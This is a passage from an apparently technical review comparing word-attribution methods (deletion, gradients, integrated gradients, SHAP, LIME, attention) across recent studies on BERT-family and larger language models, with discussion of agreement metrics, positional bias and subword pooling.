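*Reading Why* (2026), which presented a new kind of Transformer, compared deletion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and attention by using each to rank the whole words in 1,000 text pairs. For integrated gradients, each word had one dial that controlled all its subwords together, like the dial t in the second section, so there were no subword scores to pool.

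One test was to remove the top-ranked word and check whether the answer changed. Deletion came within 0.3 percentage points of the ceiling, the share of pairs in which removing some single word changes the answer. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the word whose removal lowers the probability most is usually the one whose removal changes the answer, if any does.

Agreement with highlighted words is a more independent check, though it measures what looks sensible to a reader. Deletion, which was near-perfect on the first test, scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on content words here, depending on the model. Chance was 0.36, and the method that *Reading Why* proposes scored 0.57.

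Comparisons on newer encoders, the model family that includes BERT, often measure agreement between methods instead. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared occlusion, gradient times input, SHAP, LIME and an attention-based score on DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, which sorted medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories. Each method produced a list of its 20 highest-scoring tokens, and the agreement between two methods was the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists with ten tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

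The methods agreed more in well-defined categories, where the classifier was also more accurate, than in a vague general category. An auditor could therefore treat strong disagreement as a warning sign. But Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they could not tell whether occlusion or the gradient was right when the two disagreed.

Agreement between attribution methods can also be misleading. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution methods on features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model, during sentiment classification. The methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed poorly with what happened when Xie switched features off or strengthened them. Those features are internal patterns, not words, so the numbers don't transfer to word scores, but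 gradient methods that score words can also agree because they share a flaw.

Gradients are not reliably easier to trust in newer encoders. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) compared BERT with ModernBERT, a 2024 model that encodes positions differently. Some of the texts were random sequences of 20 commas and full stops with random labels. Nothing in such a text should matter, so over many texts an unbiased method should give each position the top score about equally often.

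The plain gradient on ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but scored full stops higher than commas. Kamp and colleagues trained ten versions of each model and found that these patterns were too consistent to be chance. The methods differed on the same model, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods, although high scores for the first token could be accurate if the model really does respond more to it. The model with less bias towards certain positions tended to have more towards certain tokens, and the newer model was not better overall. The study covered four gradient scores, SHAP and LIME, but not deletion.

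Comparisons on large language models add little about whole-word deletion so far:

- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes occlusion, gradient times input and LIME, and uses a deletion test. It covers six models but only seven prompts, and it explains generated responses instead of labels.
- *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests gradient methods on film reviews with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a measure of how well the important tokens preserve the output, integrated gradients scored 0.745, random scores 0.707 and gradient times input 0.698.
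- Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, compare integrated gradients and SHAP with a new method on three models. They take rankings by GPT-4.1 as the correct answers, which tests whether a ranking looks right to another model, not whether it matches what the classifier used.

In the second of these results, integrated gradients had the highest score, although they did poorly on the BERT classifiers of You and colleagues. The measures and the models both differ, so model size may not be the reason.

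Two other papers use ideas close to deletion, but neither settles which method ranks words better. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite parts of a text fluently instead of leaving gaps. On SST-2, its scores separated the words that people had marked from the rest slightly better than integrated gradients did (0.681 against 0.665, where 0.5 is chance). *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) deletes whole words, using the procedure described earlier, to compare how stable explanations are for BERT, RoBERTa, Qwen and Llama. It uses deletion because the same procedure works on all four models and needs only their predictions, but it does not compare deletion with gradients.

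*Learning to Explain* (2026) still treats pooling as a detail of the method. It compares the results of existing explanation methods on BERT with the words that people marked as evidence, giving each word the highest score among its pieces. All the methods are therefore judged on whole words, but using the sum or the mean instead could change the ranking of the methods as well as that of the words.
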